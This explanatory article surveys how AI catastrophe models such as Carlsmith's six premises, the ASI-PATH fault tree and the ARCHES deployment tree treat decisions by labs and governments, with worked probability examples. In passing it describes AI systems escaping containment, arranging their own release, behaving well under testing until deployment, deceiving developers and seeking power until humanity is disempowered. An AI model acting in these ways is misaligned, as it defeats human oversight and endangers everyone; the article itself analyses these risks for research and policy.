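# How published AI risk models represent the choices of labs and governments

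## Ways to put a human choice into a risk model

An AI risk model is an explicit account of how artificial intelligence could lead to a catastrophe, usually with probabilities attached to some of the steps. The model may be a chain of premises, a diagram, a computer program or a narrative of the next few years, and the catastrophe is usually human extinction or something about as bad and permanent. Whatever the form, the author has to represent human decisions somehow, because the risk depends on what AI companies train and release and on what governments allow. The term "strategic choice" covers any such decision, including deploying a system, pausing, regulating and signing an agreement.

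An analyst can leave the human response out when estimating the risk from some hazards. The risk from an asteroid has a natural baseline, the chance that it hits if nobody does anything, and a deflection mission is a correction to that baseline. AI has no equivalent baseline because it exists only if people build it. The companies that make systems more capable also work on making them controllable, for ordinary commercial reasons, so even "business as usual" includes a fair amount of risk reduction. Readers of a figure such as "a 10% chance of AI catastrophe" therefore need to know whether its author already allowed for what labs and governments would do.

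Often there is no way to tell what a risk estimate assumes about the choices of labs and governments. The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI asked researchers for the probability that AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the 1,321 people who answered that version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The question didn't specify what regulation or restraint to assume, so each respondent had to decide. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, put almost the same question to the audience of a Harvard book talk, but told them to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median response beforehand fell in the 40–60% bin. Kestin and Soares accept that the extra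 clause may have pushed answers up. It is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the audience had chosen to hear about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and answered more than two years later. Nobody at the talk answered the question both with and without the clause, so the size of its effect is unknown.

Some readers of the survey have tried to use its 5% median to estimate a conditional risk, which is the probability of catastrophe if some actor makes a particular choice. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which examines whether states would keep to an AI agreement policed through computer chips, needs the risk without international coordination. It treats the median as an overall probability that already allows for possible coordination, reasons that the risk without coordination must be higher, and chooses 10% as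 roughly consistent with the survey. The step from 5% to 10% depends on the probability of coordination, which was not collected in the survey. For a respondent who thinks coordination would remove the danger entirely, the two figures are consistent only if coordination has a 50% chance. A respondent who gives coordination a 10% chance could not put the risk without it above about 5.6%.

A properly calculated overall estimate of AI risk, usually called p(doom), averages over what people might do. But the average doesn't show how likely each choice is or how much risk would follow from it. A commenter on the forum post *stop talking about p doom* was therefore partly right to complain that p(doom) "isn't conditioned on anything we actually do about AI risk" and so breeds fatalism.

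### Four treatments

A model can treat a strategic choice as a chance node, a variable with a probability for each value it might take. The model then combines the probability that a lab deploys a system with the probabilities of technical outcomes, such as whether training went as intended, to produce a single number. Joseph Carlsmith treats deployment this way in his estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI, where it is one of six premises, each with its own probability.

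An author can instead write several branches, each describing in detail what follows from a different option. The branches may or may not have probabilities. The scenario AI 2027, for example, has a race ending and a slowdown ending.

A model can also leave the choice open by using a decision node, a variable that has options but no probability and that a named decision-maker sets. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) distinguishes random variables, whose values depend on factors outside the model, from decision variables, whose values depend on decisions that the model informs. For example, if a lab director is using a model to decide whether to deploy, it isn't useful for the model to output a 0.6 probability that the director will deploy.

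The remaining method is to assume a particular choice without stating the assumption. Readers then can't tell whether the reported risk is conditional on that choice or is an overall risk. Kestin and Soares also assumed a choice, but they stated it in the wording of their question, so readers can see that their estimate is conditional.

Fault trees and Bayesian networks are two of the three kinds of diagram that recur in the published models. A fault tree works back from a catastrophe to the combinations of events that would cause it, joining them with AND and OR gates. Engineers have long used fault trees to assess the safety of nuclear plants. A human choice appears in the tree as another event that either happens or doesn't. A Bayesian network is a graph of chance nodes, each with a table of its probabilities for each combination of states of the nodes that feed into it. The probability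 of any complete course of events is the product of the relevant entries, one from each table. Shachter, in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, points out that ordinary fault trees need additions to represent a common cause, such as one power supply feeding two sensors, while a network needs only two extra arrows. Commercial pressure that leads a lab both to cut testing short and to release early would also be a common cause.

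An influence diagram is a graph of chance nodes, decision nodes and outcomes, with arrows showing what affects or informs what. *Agent Incentives* (2021) calls the arrows into a decision node information links, because they show what the decision-maker knows when choosing. The analyst supplies probabilities for the chance nodes and values for the outcomes, and works out which choice has the highest expected value. After a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that nobody has settled which of these forms suits which AI risk.

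### One lab

Suppose a lab has built a system that has a 0.5 probability of being misaligned, meaning that it pursues objectives its developers did not intend. The lab deploys the system with probability 0.6, whether or not it is misaligned. A deployed misaligned system causes a catastrophe with probability 0.4, and nothing else can cause one.

With deployment as a chance node, the risk is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12. With deployment written out as branches, the risk is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 if the lab deploys and 0 if it withholds. The two results agree, since 0.12 is the average of 0.20 and 0 with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, but the single figure combines the lab's choice with the danger of the system. If the lab's board grows more cautious and the probability of deployment drops to 0.3, the single figure halves to 0.06 even though the technology hasn't changed. A lab that is certain to deploy a system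 with a 0.3 chance of being misaligned also produces a risk of 0.12. Someone who has only the 0.12 therefore can't distinguish a dangerous system that the lab might withhold from a safer one that it is certain to deploy.

When deployment is a decision node, the model gives a risk of catastrophe for each option: 0.20 if the lab deploys and 0 if it withholds. Choosing between them also requires a value for each outcome. Suppose a deployment without a catastrophe is worth B to the lab, a catastrophe is a loss of C, and withholding is worth nothing. Deploying then has an expected value of 0.8B − 0.2C, which is better than withholding if C is less than 4B. A lab that counts only its own losses and a government that counts everyone's could accept the same risk estimates and still prefer opposite options.

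A lab's choice also depends on what it knows. Suppose the lab runs a test that flags 80% of misaligned systems and never flags an aligned one, and the model has an arrow from the test result to the decision. A lab that deploys only unflagged systems will deploy all the aligned ones (0.5) and the misaligned ones that the test misses (0.1), which comes to 0.6 again. But the risk falls to 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, a third of what it was. This policy makes sense for any lab that considers a catastrophe between 1.5 and 14 times as bad as a good deployment is good. The risk therefore depends as much on what the lab knows when it deploys as on how often it deploys, and a model that enters "deploys: 0.6" as a standalone factor can't represent that knowledge.

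A reader can separate a human choice from the rest of a published risk estimate if the choice has its own probability in the calculation. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne list four ways humanity might survive AI: science stalls, humanity bans the research, powerful systems turn out to have tolerable goals, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so they multiply the four probabilities of failure, each conditional on the earlier failures. They do this for several imaginary forecasters. Because the ban's failure is one of the four probabilities, dividing a forecaster's result by it gives that forecaster's risk with a ban ruled out.

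| Imaginary forecaster in Cappelen and colleagues | Chance of a ban | Risk of destruction | Risk with a ban ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| "Alignment fan" | 20% | 21.6% | 27% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 30% | 47.9% | 68.4% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 65.6% | 72.9% |

In the bottom two rows, the pessimist and the "cultural plateau fan" ("cultural plateau" is the name for a ban) appear to be nearly 18 points apart. Without the ban, the gap shrinks to under 5 points. Most of their difference comes from a forecast about politics, which the headline numbers don't show.

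A coin flip is also an awkward way to represent a ban because the person using the model may influence the outcome. Elsewhere in the article, Cappelen and colleagues advise people who take a ban seriously to work for one by making sure that AI accidents lead to political action. The probability that someone following this advice should enter therefore depends partly on what they themselves will do.

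### A second lab

If a rival deploys an equivalent system with probability 0.5 when the first lab withholds, the risk after withholding rises from zero to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.10. The risk after deploying is 0.20, so the overall risk rises to 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.16.

The first lab's decision changes too. If the lab loses C in a catastrophe, whoever causes it, deploying now is better than withholding as long as C is less than eight times B. Without a rival, the limit was four times B. A lab for which a catastrophe is six times as bad as a good deployment is good would therefore withhold on its own but deploy when it has a rival, even though neither the system nor the lab's values have changed. This race effect comes entirely from the 0.5 probability that the first lab assigns to the rival deploying.

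The rival's choice, which the first lab's model gives a probability of 0.5, would be a decision node in the rival's own model, and the rival's analysts would represent the first lab's behaviour as a chance node. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2019) shows this switch in a diagram of an auction with two bidders, Brenda and Charles. In Brenda's version, Charles's decision node becomes a chance node because she is uncertain what he will bid. Shachter gives a medical example in which a patient chooses a treatment after a screening test. The health provider who decides whether to offer the test doesn't control that choice, so must treat it as uncertain. Analysts disagree about how to fill in such a node. Game theorists solve for an equilibrium among the players, while *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) recommends subjective probabilities for the opponent's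 goals, resources and reasoning.

A choice that one actor controls is a chance node for an actor who doesn't, so modelers have to state whose decision a model serves before anybody can check whether its choices are in the right place. Given the same facts, an international body with authority over both labs can hold both back and reduce the risk to 0, while a national regulator that controls only the first lab can get it no lower than 0.10. An insurer or a newspaper reader controls neither lab and would use the 0.16 figure. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe reached a similar view from practical considerations. They expected the field to need several models because different governance questions call for different structures.

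### Seeing a pause and imposing one

Suppose news breaks that a leading lab has paused a deployment. Whether the model's figure for "lab withholds" is the right estimate of the new risk depends on why the lab paused.

In the earlier example, the lab with the test deploys only what the test does not flag. The rival is still present and does not know the test result, and we now assume that its system shares any flaw in the first lab's. The test never flags an aligned system, so if the first lab withholds its system, an onlooker can conclude that the system is misaligned. The rival's system is then misaligned too, and the risk is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. If a government had ordered the lab to withhold its system without looking at any test, the order would give no information about whether the system was misaligned. The chance of misalignment would stay at 0.5, and the risk would be 0.10.

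| First lab's choice | Risk after observing the choice | Risk after setting it from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Deploys | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Withholds | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Pausing is the safer course in the right-hand column, which is the one that matters to a government considering a mandatory pause. Deployment looks safer in the middle column only because careful labs deploy the systems that pass. If an analyst collected records from many such labs, saw that catastrophes tended to follow pauses, and advised against pausing, they would have the effect of a pause backwards.

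Statisticians mark the difference with the do-operator. P(catastrophe | pause) is the probability of catastrophe given that we observe a pause, and P(catastrophe | do(pause)) is the probability when something outside the system forces the pause to happen. To calculate the second, we cut the arrows that normally lead into the pause variable and leave the rest of the network alone. In Shachter's example, a petrol gauge with its needle at "full" is good evidence of a full tank, but pushing the needle to "full" adds no petrol. He also shows that a network with an arrow from tank to gauge and one with the arrow reversed can have identical probabilities but give completely different predictions of what happens when somebody moves the needle. The person drawing the diagram therefore has to know which way the causes run, because the probabilities alone don't show it. *Agent Incentives* warns that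 influence diagrams do not in general have a causal meaning unless their authors assume one.

Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, model a state that threatens retaliation against a possible attacker and may word the threat explicitly or vaguely. The state is militarily strong or weak with equal probability. In the equilibrium they examine, it makes an explicit threat only when strong, and the attacker holds off only when the state is strong, whatever the message. Anyone who observes an explicit threat can therefore infer strength, and the threatening state's expected payoff given an explicit threat is 1. If allies force the state to make the same explicit threat regardless of its strength, the attacker still attacks if the state is weak, and the expected payoff is 0.

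In *The Precipice Revisited*, the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes between reducing a risk and learning more about its size when he explains why he is less worried about extreme climate change. Emissions are heading for a lower path than the worst projections partly because people acted, which reduced the risk. The likely range for climate sensitivity, the warming that follows from a doubling of carbon dioxide, has narrowed from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C because scientists learned more. A pause by an AI lab can both lower the risk and be a sign that the risk was higher than outsiders thought.

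"What is the risk if the leading lab pauses?" is a poor question to ask an expert because it leaves out why the lab pauses. One expert will picture a pause by treaty, while another will think that no lab would stop unless it had seen something frightening, and will give a higher estimate. The two can give different estimates even if they share the same beliefs about the technology.

The effect of a pause imposed from outside still depends on whether the rival can respond. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) distinguishes interventions made before the other players choose their policies from those made after. If the rival has already committed to a policy, its probability of deploying stays at 0.5 and the pause leaves a risk of 0.10. If it learns of the pause in time to reconsider, it might see an opportunity and deploy with probability 0.8, for a risk of 0.16, or it might see a reason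 to stop too and deploy with probability 0.2, for a risk of 0.04.

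## Two early models: ASI-PATH and the ARCHES deployment tree

Two early models represent human choices differently. In 2016, Barrett and Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute drew a fault tree called ASI-PATH and attached possible safety policies to it from outside. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) sorts AI disasters by what the developers had known and decided. Neither model originally included probabilities, but a later paper added some to ASI-PATH.

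### ASI-PATH

ASI-PATH covers one kind of scenario, in which people build a "seed AI" that can improve its own hardware or software, and each version builds a more capable successor. This "takeoff" ends in an artificial superintelligence, or ASI, which is far more intelligent than humans in every respect. The ASI gains what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead to dominate the world completely, and uses it to cause a catastrophe.

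The catastrophe at the top of the tree requires both that the ASI has a decisive strategic advantage and that its actions are unsafe. Each of these in turn requires three conditions, so preventing any one of the six prevents the catastrophe.

| Condition | Whose conduct matters | Interventions attached |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence through takeoff is possible | Nobody's | None |
| Somebody creates a seed AI | AI projects and their funders | Review boards |
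| Containment fails | AI projects, and anyone able to restrain the AI | Review boards, human enhancement, AI confinement, AI enforcement |
| Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail | AI projects, and anyone who interferes with them | Encouraging safety research |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | The AI's | None |
| Nothing deters the ASI | Anyone able to threaten it | None |

The lower layers contain several decisions by AI projects, drawn as ordinary events. A seed AI can come from a new design or from a scan of a human brain, and every route requires somebody to run a project, except the one in which a network of AIs "wakes up" by itself. Containment can fail because the developers never use any. Barrett and Baum suggest that they might lack the ability, think it wouldn't work or want the ASI to gain the advantage. Goal safety can fail because of a bad theory, a coding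 error or sabotage, but also because nobody tries to achieve it. Governments appear much less often. They can set up review boards, and "a misguided governing body" is one of the adversaries that might interfere with an AI's goals.

The five interventions are decision nodes, as in an influence diagram. Vertical lines connect causes to the failures above them, and horizontal arrows run from each intervention to the events it could make more or less likely. Review boards would assess projects and could recommend stopping them. Their arrows point to each route to a seed AI and to the event in which developers use no containment. Human enhancement has arrows only to the slow forms of takeoff, since even enhanced people couldn't keep up with a fast one. AI confinement restricts what the system can do, and AI enforcement uses other AIs to restrain it. Both have arrows to the ASI's escape from containment.

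Encouraging safety research has 30 arrows in the tree, one for each combination of three approaches to goal safety (mathematical proof before launch, training during takeoff, and anything else), five ways each approach can fail, and two periods in which the failure can happen. Barrett and Baum keep the arrows separate because encouragement could affect these combinations differently. For example, it might easily lead a lab to attempt a proof before launch but do little to repair a bad theory in the middle of a takeoff.

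Barrett and Baum don't say who sets these decision nodes. They list governments, companies, universities, funders, civil society and researchers as actors who could carry out the interventions. The layout best suits a government or funder trying to influence labs it doesn't run. A lab using the model would need to turn "no attempt at goal safety" into a decision node, because the lab makes that choice itself. A government doesn't fully control its intervention, since a national review board can miss foreign or secret projects.

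Every event in the published tree is either true or false. Barrett and Baum left probabilities to future work because they considered many of them highly uncertain. They were also unsure about some of the logic, and marked two junctions "AND/OR?". One of these joins the safety measures built in before takeoff to those taken during it. The junction is an AND gate if either set of measures is enough to keep the AI's goals safe, since both would have to fail, and an OR gate if both sets are needed. If each set has an independent 0.5 chance of failing, the chance of unsafe goals is 0.25 with an AND gate and 0.75 with an OR gate.

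Barrett and Baum wrote that analysts could use event probabilities to estimate the overall risk and evaluate specific interventions. In their plain-language summary, they likewise wrote that future probabilities would make it possible to estimate how effective each intervention is. Analysts would need two probabilities for each affected event, one with the intervention and one without it.

### A first set of numbers

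In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) used ASI-PATH to represent a dispute between Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Bostrom thinks that an AI with bad values might behave well until it is strong enough to take over, while Goertzel expects it to reveal those values before then. Goertzel is also more hopeful that people can teach an AI good values and that an AI might develop them on its own. The three authors chose the probabilities to represent each man's position, and weighted the positions by how convincing they found them.

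| Condition | Bostrom's position | Goertzel's position | Weight on Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Humans fail to make the goals safe | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| The AI fails to make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Multiplying down the columns gives a risk of about 0.51 for Bostrom and 0.10 for Goertzel. The weighted version gives about 0.25.

Baum and colleagues set the probabilities of the other three conditions, including the creation of a seed AI, to 1 "for convenience". They warn that 0.25 is probably too high as a result, since the creation of a seed AI is "by no means guaranteed". It makes more sense to read the figure as the risk if somebody builds a seed AI, takeoff is possible and nothing deters the result. Someone who accepts everything else but gives a seed AI a 30% chance of being built would put the overall risk below 8%. Baum and colleagues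 produced the inputs with little effort, for illustration, and say that many could be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

The calculation still depends on human choices when the probability of creation is set to 1. Baum and colleagues note that the chance of failing to make the goals safe depends on how hard people try, so the 0.9 and 0.4 combine a view about technical difficulty with an unstated assumption about effort.

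They also use the model to examine AI confinement as a policy. In the original diagrams, confinement affects only the chance that an ASI escapes, although Barrett and Baum say the arrows they drew are just examples. Baum and colleagues point out that cutting an AI off from people could also make it harder for the AI to learn human values. Suppose strong confinement halves the chance that containment fails. With the Bostrom numbers, this reduces the risk whatever it does to the AI's goals, because the chance of unsafe goals starts at 0.9 and can't exceed 1. With the Goertzel numbers, that chance starts at 0.4, and confinement increases the risk if it raises that chance above 0.8. Bostrom and Goertzel do disagree about confinement. Bostrom has proposed physically isolating the scientists on a single international project, while Goertzel thinks an open project would be safer.

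ASI-PATH leaves out disasters that don't involve world domination. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) defines a "major strategic advantage" as one large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society. An AI with this advantage could act too early and kill hundreds of millions of people without ever being able to take over the world.

### The ARCHES deployment tree

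Critch and Krueger wrote ARCHES as a research agenda for AI scientists. Its deployment tree shows how developers could end up deploying an AI system that kills everyone. They call a system "prepotent" if deploying it would change the world at least as much as humanity has, and no group of people could stop or reverse the change. A system might be prepotent without being superintelligent if it could replicate itself very fast or had enough skill at manipulating nations. They call a prepotent system misaligned if humanity could not survive its deployment. They expect prepotent systems to usually be misaligned unless people make a serious effort to prevent it, because humans need air, water, food and a narrow range of temperatures, and machines do not.

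"Deployment" includes the moment when a system already in use becomes prepotent or misaligned, so a disastrous deployment can happen without anyone making a decision at that moment.

The tree consists of four questions about the developers, asked in order.

Critch and Krueger first ask whether any single team was primarily responsible for the event. If none was, they call it an *uncoordinated development*. In their example, one group runs an AI system that manages machine-learning work online but lacks some key ability. Another group publishes an algorithm that provides that ability, and the system finds the algorithm and becomes prepotent. Each group may have had good local reasons to continue its work, much as countries do when they keep emitting carbon.

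If one team was responsible, the next question is whether it failed to see that the system was or would become prepotent. If so, the event is classed as *unrecognized prepotence*. The developers may never have checked, or the system may have hidden what it could do. Such a team has designed its safety measures for a weaker system, so it probably missed the misalignment too, but the event still belongs in this class because the question about prepotence comes first. *Unrecognized misalignment* therefore covers only teams that knew how powerful their system was, and perhaps meant to use it to improve the world permanently, but wrongly thought it was safe.

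The remaining teams knew their system was both prepotent and misaligned. If the deployment happened without their permission, it was *involuntary*. Somebody may have released the system by accident, hackers or soldiers may have taken it, or the system may have arranged its own release. This class also includes systems that become dangerous after release, for example because a war has left humanity less able to cope with them.

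The remaining class is *voluntary deployment*, in which the developers knew the system was dangerous and released it anyway. Critch and Krueger give three possible motives: indifference to human survival, malice (such as a military hoping to threaten its enemies) and confusion, where a bad moral argument persuades someone who would normally care. Voluntary deployment has its own class because some group could still choose to release a lethal system even if the remedies for the other classes, such as good alignment methods and secure laboratories, all succeeded. Preventing that requires control over who can build and deploy such systems, which would also help against theft.

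The tree has no good category for a lab that knowingly takes a risk. Suppose a lab believes that its prepotent system has a 10% chance of being misaligned, deploys it anyway, and the system turns out to be misaligned. Because the lab didn't know this, the disaster would probably count as unrecognized misalignment, together with those caused by labs that were sure their systems were safe. But the lab knowingly accepted a 10% risk of human extinction, and a limit on acceptable risk might have prevented the deployment. Races make labs more likely to take such risks. Critch and Krueger treat unsafe development races as a background condition that raises the chance of every class of deployment, including involuntary ones, because a lab in a hurry has less time for security.

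None of the four questions is about governments. Militaries appear in the examples as thieves or developers, but a government's failure to regulate a lab doesn't change how the disaster is classified.

### Comparing the two

If a lab's leaders don't care whether humanity survives and knowingly release a dangerous system, ARCHES classifies the release as a voluntary deployment. ASI-PATH represents the same attitude as several separate events, because the lab neither contains the system nor tries to make its goals safe.

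Separating these events causes errors when an analyst multiplies their probabilities. Suppose one lab in ten is reckless, and its containment and goal safety both fail. At the other nine, each safeguard fails independently with probability 0.2. Across all ten labs, each safeguard fails 28% of the time, and multiplying the two averages gives about 8%, but the true probability that both fail is nearly 14%. The analyst can correct the error by making the second probability conditional on the first, but must know about the reckless lab to do so.

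Fault trees have a more serious problem when actors respond to one another. Suppose a careful domestic project has a 0.5 chance of building the first seed AI, which would cause a catastrophe with probability 0.2. A careless foreign project has a 0.3 chance of being first, and its AI would cause a catastrophe with probability 0.6. The total risk of catastrophe is 0.28. ASI-PATH has a single condition for the creation of a seed AI, which has a probability of 0.8 in this example. Once a seed AI exists, the average risk of catastrophe is 0.35.

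Now a national review board stops the domestic project. An analyst who lowers the chance of creation to 0.3 and changes nothing else will report a risk of about 0.11. The correct figure is 0.18, because the only project left is the careless one. If the foreign project takes advantage of the domestic project's absence and its chance of success rises to 0.6, the risk is 0.36, which is higher than it was without the board.

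Splitting the tree by project would fix the first of these errors. To represent the foreign response, the analyst must also make that project's chances depend on what the board does. If the board also reacts to the foreign project, the result is a loop, which a fault tree can't contain. Jackson and colleagues note that traditional risk assessment handles feedback badly and that standard Bayesian networks can't represent it directly either. System-Theoretic Process Analysis, an engineering method, does include feedback. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes it as modeling a system as nested control loops.

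*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies harms to whole societies, up to and including extinction, with a tree structured much like the one in ARCHES, although it doesn't cite ARCHES. It divides deliberate or knowing harm into willful indifference, criminal weaponization and state weaponization, so harm by governments now has its own class. Involuntary deployment is no longer a separate class, and TASRA treats a lab leak as an example of an AI whose impact was "bigger than expected". *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of published AI risks, includes TASRA among its sources, and Carlsmith cites ARCHES when he discusses deployment.

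Each tree is exhaustive for the kind of disaster it covers. Critch and Russell concede that this doesn't make a classification useful, since sorting disasters by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also be exhaustive. Their classes do call for different remedies, but without probabilities a planner can't tell which remedy deserves the most money.

Even knowing the share of risk in each class would not be enough to work out how much a safety measure reduces risk. Suppose unrecognized prepotence accounts for 40% of the risk in ARCHES, and somebody invents a perfect test for prepotence. If half of the teams that get a warning deploy anyway, wrongly believing that their systems are aligned, those disasters still happen but fall into the next class. The test then removes 20% of the risk instead of 40%. The reduction depends on how often developers hold back after a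 warning, which the tree does not include.

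## Carlsmith's six premises: deployment as a probability

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, assigned a probability to each step from building a dangerous AI system to permanently losing control to it, including the steps at which developers might hold back. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote the report while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. His premise-based estimate is the product of the probabilities of six claims, each conditional on the earlier ones.

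The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS systems. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion (advanced capability). It also makes and carries out plans (agentic planning) and has a reasonably accurate idea of what it could achieve by gaining power over people (strategic awareness). Carlsmith worries about misaligned power-seeking, in which problems with an AI's objectives lead it to gain or keep power in ways its developers did not intend.

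| Premise (by 2070, given the premises above it) | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines: building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty: systems that would not seek power in misaligned ways if deployed are much harder to build than systems that would, but that are at least superficially attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
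| 4. High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power in misaligned ways and together cause, say, over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Disempowerment: this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Catastrophe: the disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the product to about 5% and asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind.

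In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%, but he announced only the new total. He explained the change in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He had given APS systems a 65% chance of becoming feasible, so an overall risk of 5% meant he was about 92% confident that things would be fine once they did. He realised that he expected to be more frightened than that when he faced such machines. He doesn't say which premises he changed. The premises on timelines and high-impact failures both stood at 65%, and raising either to 100% brings the product to only 7.9%. To get above 10%, he must also have changed something else, or counted more scenarios that don't fit the premises.

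Carlsmith's latest published estimate, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), is a "double-digit" probability that the technology AI companies are building will destroy humanity's entire future. He gave no end date or breakdown, so only his 2021 credences show how much of his estimate depends on human conduct.

### How a developer decides

Misaligned systems are dangerous only if somebody uses them or they escape, and people usually avoid technology they can't make safe. If engineers couldn't stop planes from crashing, Carlsmith argues, we would expect people not to fly, rather than to die in crashes all the time. A cleaning robot that might kill the owner's cat would be hard to sell. Failures are also expensive. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing an estimated $20 billion directly, and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Anyone who creates a doomsday virus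 also has a strong personal reason not to release it.

Carlsmith describes the deployment decision to explain why developers might deploy misaligned systems anyway. He defines deployment as the point when a system leaves the laboratory and gains real-world influence, even if only through people following its instructions. Companies often release systems in stages, but he treats deployment as a single moment for simplicity. If a system breaks out of its training environment, he calls that unintentional deployment.

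He then imagines a lab, company or government that has built an APS system and must choose whether to deploy it, test it further, retrain it or scrap it. He stipulates that the system is misaligned and that the decision-makers don't know this. Their beliefs depend on how hard they have looked, how good their tests are and how closely the tests resemble real use. They also depend on their experience of earlier failures and on whether the system is deceiving them.

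The decision-makers consider two possibilities. If the system is aligned, deploying it could bring profit, power, prestige, solutions to social problems and a lead over competitors. If it is misaligned, it might still make money for a while, and they might expect to contain any trouble. But it could also fail as a product, lead to lawsuits and regulation, endanger the decision-makers and their families, and harm everyone else. They weight the value of each possibility by how likely they think it is, add the results, and compare the total with the alternatives. In an influence diagram, deployment would be a decision node.

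The weighing can go wrong, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a lab values an aligned deployment at 10, waiting at 0, and a misaligned deployment at −98 (a short-term gain of 2 minus a later loss of 100). The lab will deploy if it thinks the chance of misalignment is below about 9%. If its tests suggest a 5% chance, it deploys, even though the system in Carlsmith's case is misaligned.

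Competition makes the lab more willing to take the risk, as in the earlier example with two labs. Even without a rival, the lab accepts far more risk than society would want. If a misaligned deployment would do 1,000 units of harm to society instead of 100, a decision-maker who counted all of that harm would refuse to deploy at any risk above about 1%. Carlsmith compares this gap to climate change, where emitters don't bear most of the harm they cause. Races can also escalate, as each developer accepts more risk because the others have. But he doesn't think this is inevitable. Drug companies also benefit from being first, and they haven't obviously raced to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation, liability and market forces keep standards up.

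The number of developers matters too. Once one developer can build APS systems, more will be able to over time unless someone prevents it, and some will be reckless or overconfident. If 20 developers each have a 95% chance of holding back, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 hold back is only 36%.

Carlsmith is more concerned about systems that perform very well in testing than about obviously useless or disobedient ones, which he doesn't expect anyone to deploy intentionally. In his analogy, scientists breed chimpanzees that are much smarter than humans and will design vaccines or military strategies in return for food and entertainment. Everybody can see that the chimps might seize power if they got the chance. But during a pandemic there would be strong pressure to use them, and politicians and companies that refused would lose to those that used them.

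Good test results are less reassuring when a system might be deceptive. A misaligned system with long-term goals has a reason to behave well until deployment gives it more influence, and to persuade its developers that they have solved deception. Developers will know about this possibility, but a test that detects lying in a weak system may not detect it in a much more capable one.

This describes a choice, with a decision-maker, options, beliefs and payoffs, but without numbers. It affects the 5% estimate only by informing the credences Carlsmith gives his premises, so a reader can't calculate how higher legal penalties or fewer developers would change that estimate.

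### Where the premises contain human choices

Even the timelines premise depends on choices, since a long moratorium on AI research could delay APS systems past 2070. Carlsmith bases his 65% estimate on forecasts of AI progress and on expert opinion, and invites readers to substitute their own.

The incentives premise is about whether people would have reason to build APS systems, not whether they decide to. Carlsmith says that if people want tables and only flammable ones can be made, there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if buyers would prefer safer ones. A government could weaken the incentives through taxes or bans. But Carlsmith's 20% doubt about the premise comes mainly from the possibility that planning and strategic awareness might not be very useful, and he doesn't mention policy.

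The alignment premise depends on decision-makers' choices as well as technical difficulty, because it refers to systems that are "superficially attractive to deploy". Carlsmith expects public backlash, regulation, liability and the threat of personal harm to make uncertain systems less attractive. A tougher liability law could therefore reduce the probability of this premise as well as the next one.

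In a shorter version of the argument in the report's appendix, Carlsmith doesn't assume strong incentives and gives the alignment premise 35% instead of 40%, because weaker incentives make it harder for a misaligned system to count as attractive. Given his 80% for strong incentives, this implies a probability of about 15% for the premise when strong incentives are absent. These numbers are rough, but they suggest that commercial incentives affect his estimate through the alignment premise as well as through the premise about incentives.

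Most of the human choices are in premise 4, on high-impact failures. Carlsmith thinks the first three premises, if true, make such failures much more likely, because people will probably be building misaligned systems that some of them are tempted to deploy. He points to "a lot of relevant actors in the world, with widely varying degrees of caution". He is also "pessimistic about prospects for international coordination", citing climate change, and about making developers bear the full consequences of the risks they take. He expects the less responsible developers to use APS systems despite the danger, which would pressure the others to follow.

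He gives three reasons for the other 35%. First, there would probably be many warning shots, and the premise is true only if society fails to respond to them adequately. Warning shots are his term for misaligned power-seeking by weaker systems that people notice and stop. Second, the systems might have limited capabilities or short-term goals, which would reduce the damage. Third, $1 trillion is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so developers and governments would have strong reasons to prevent such losses.

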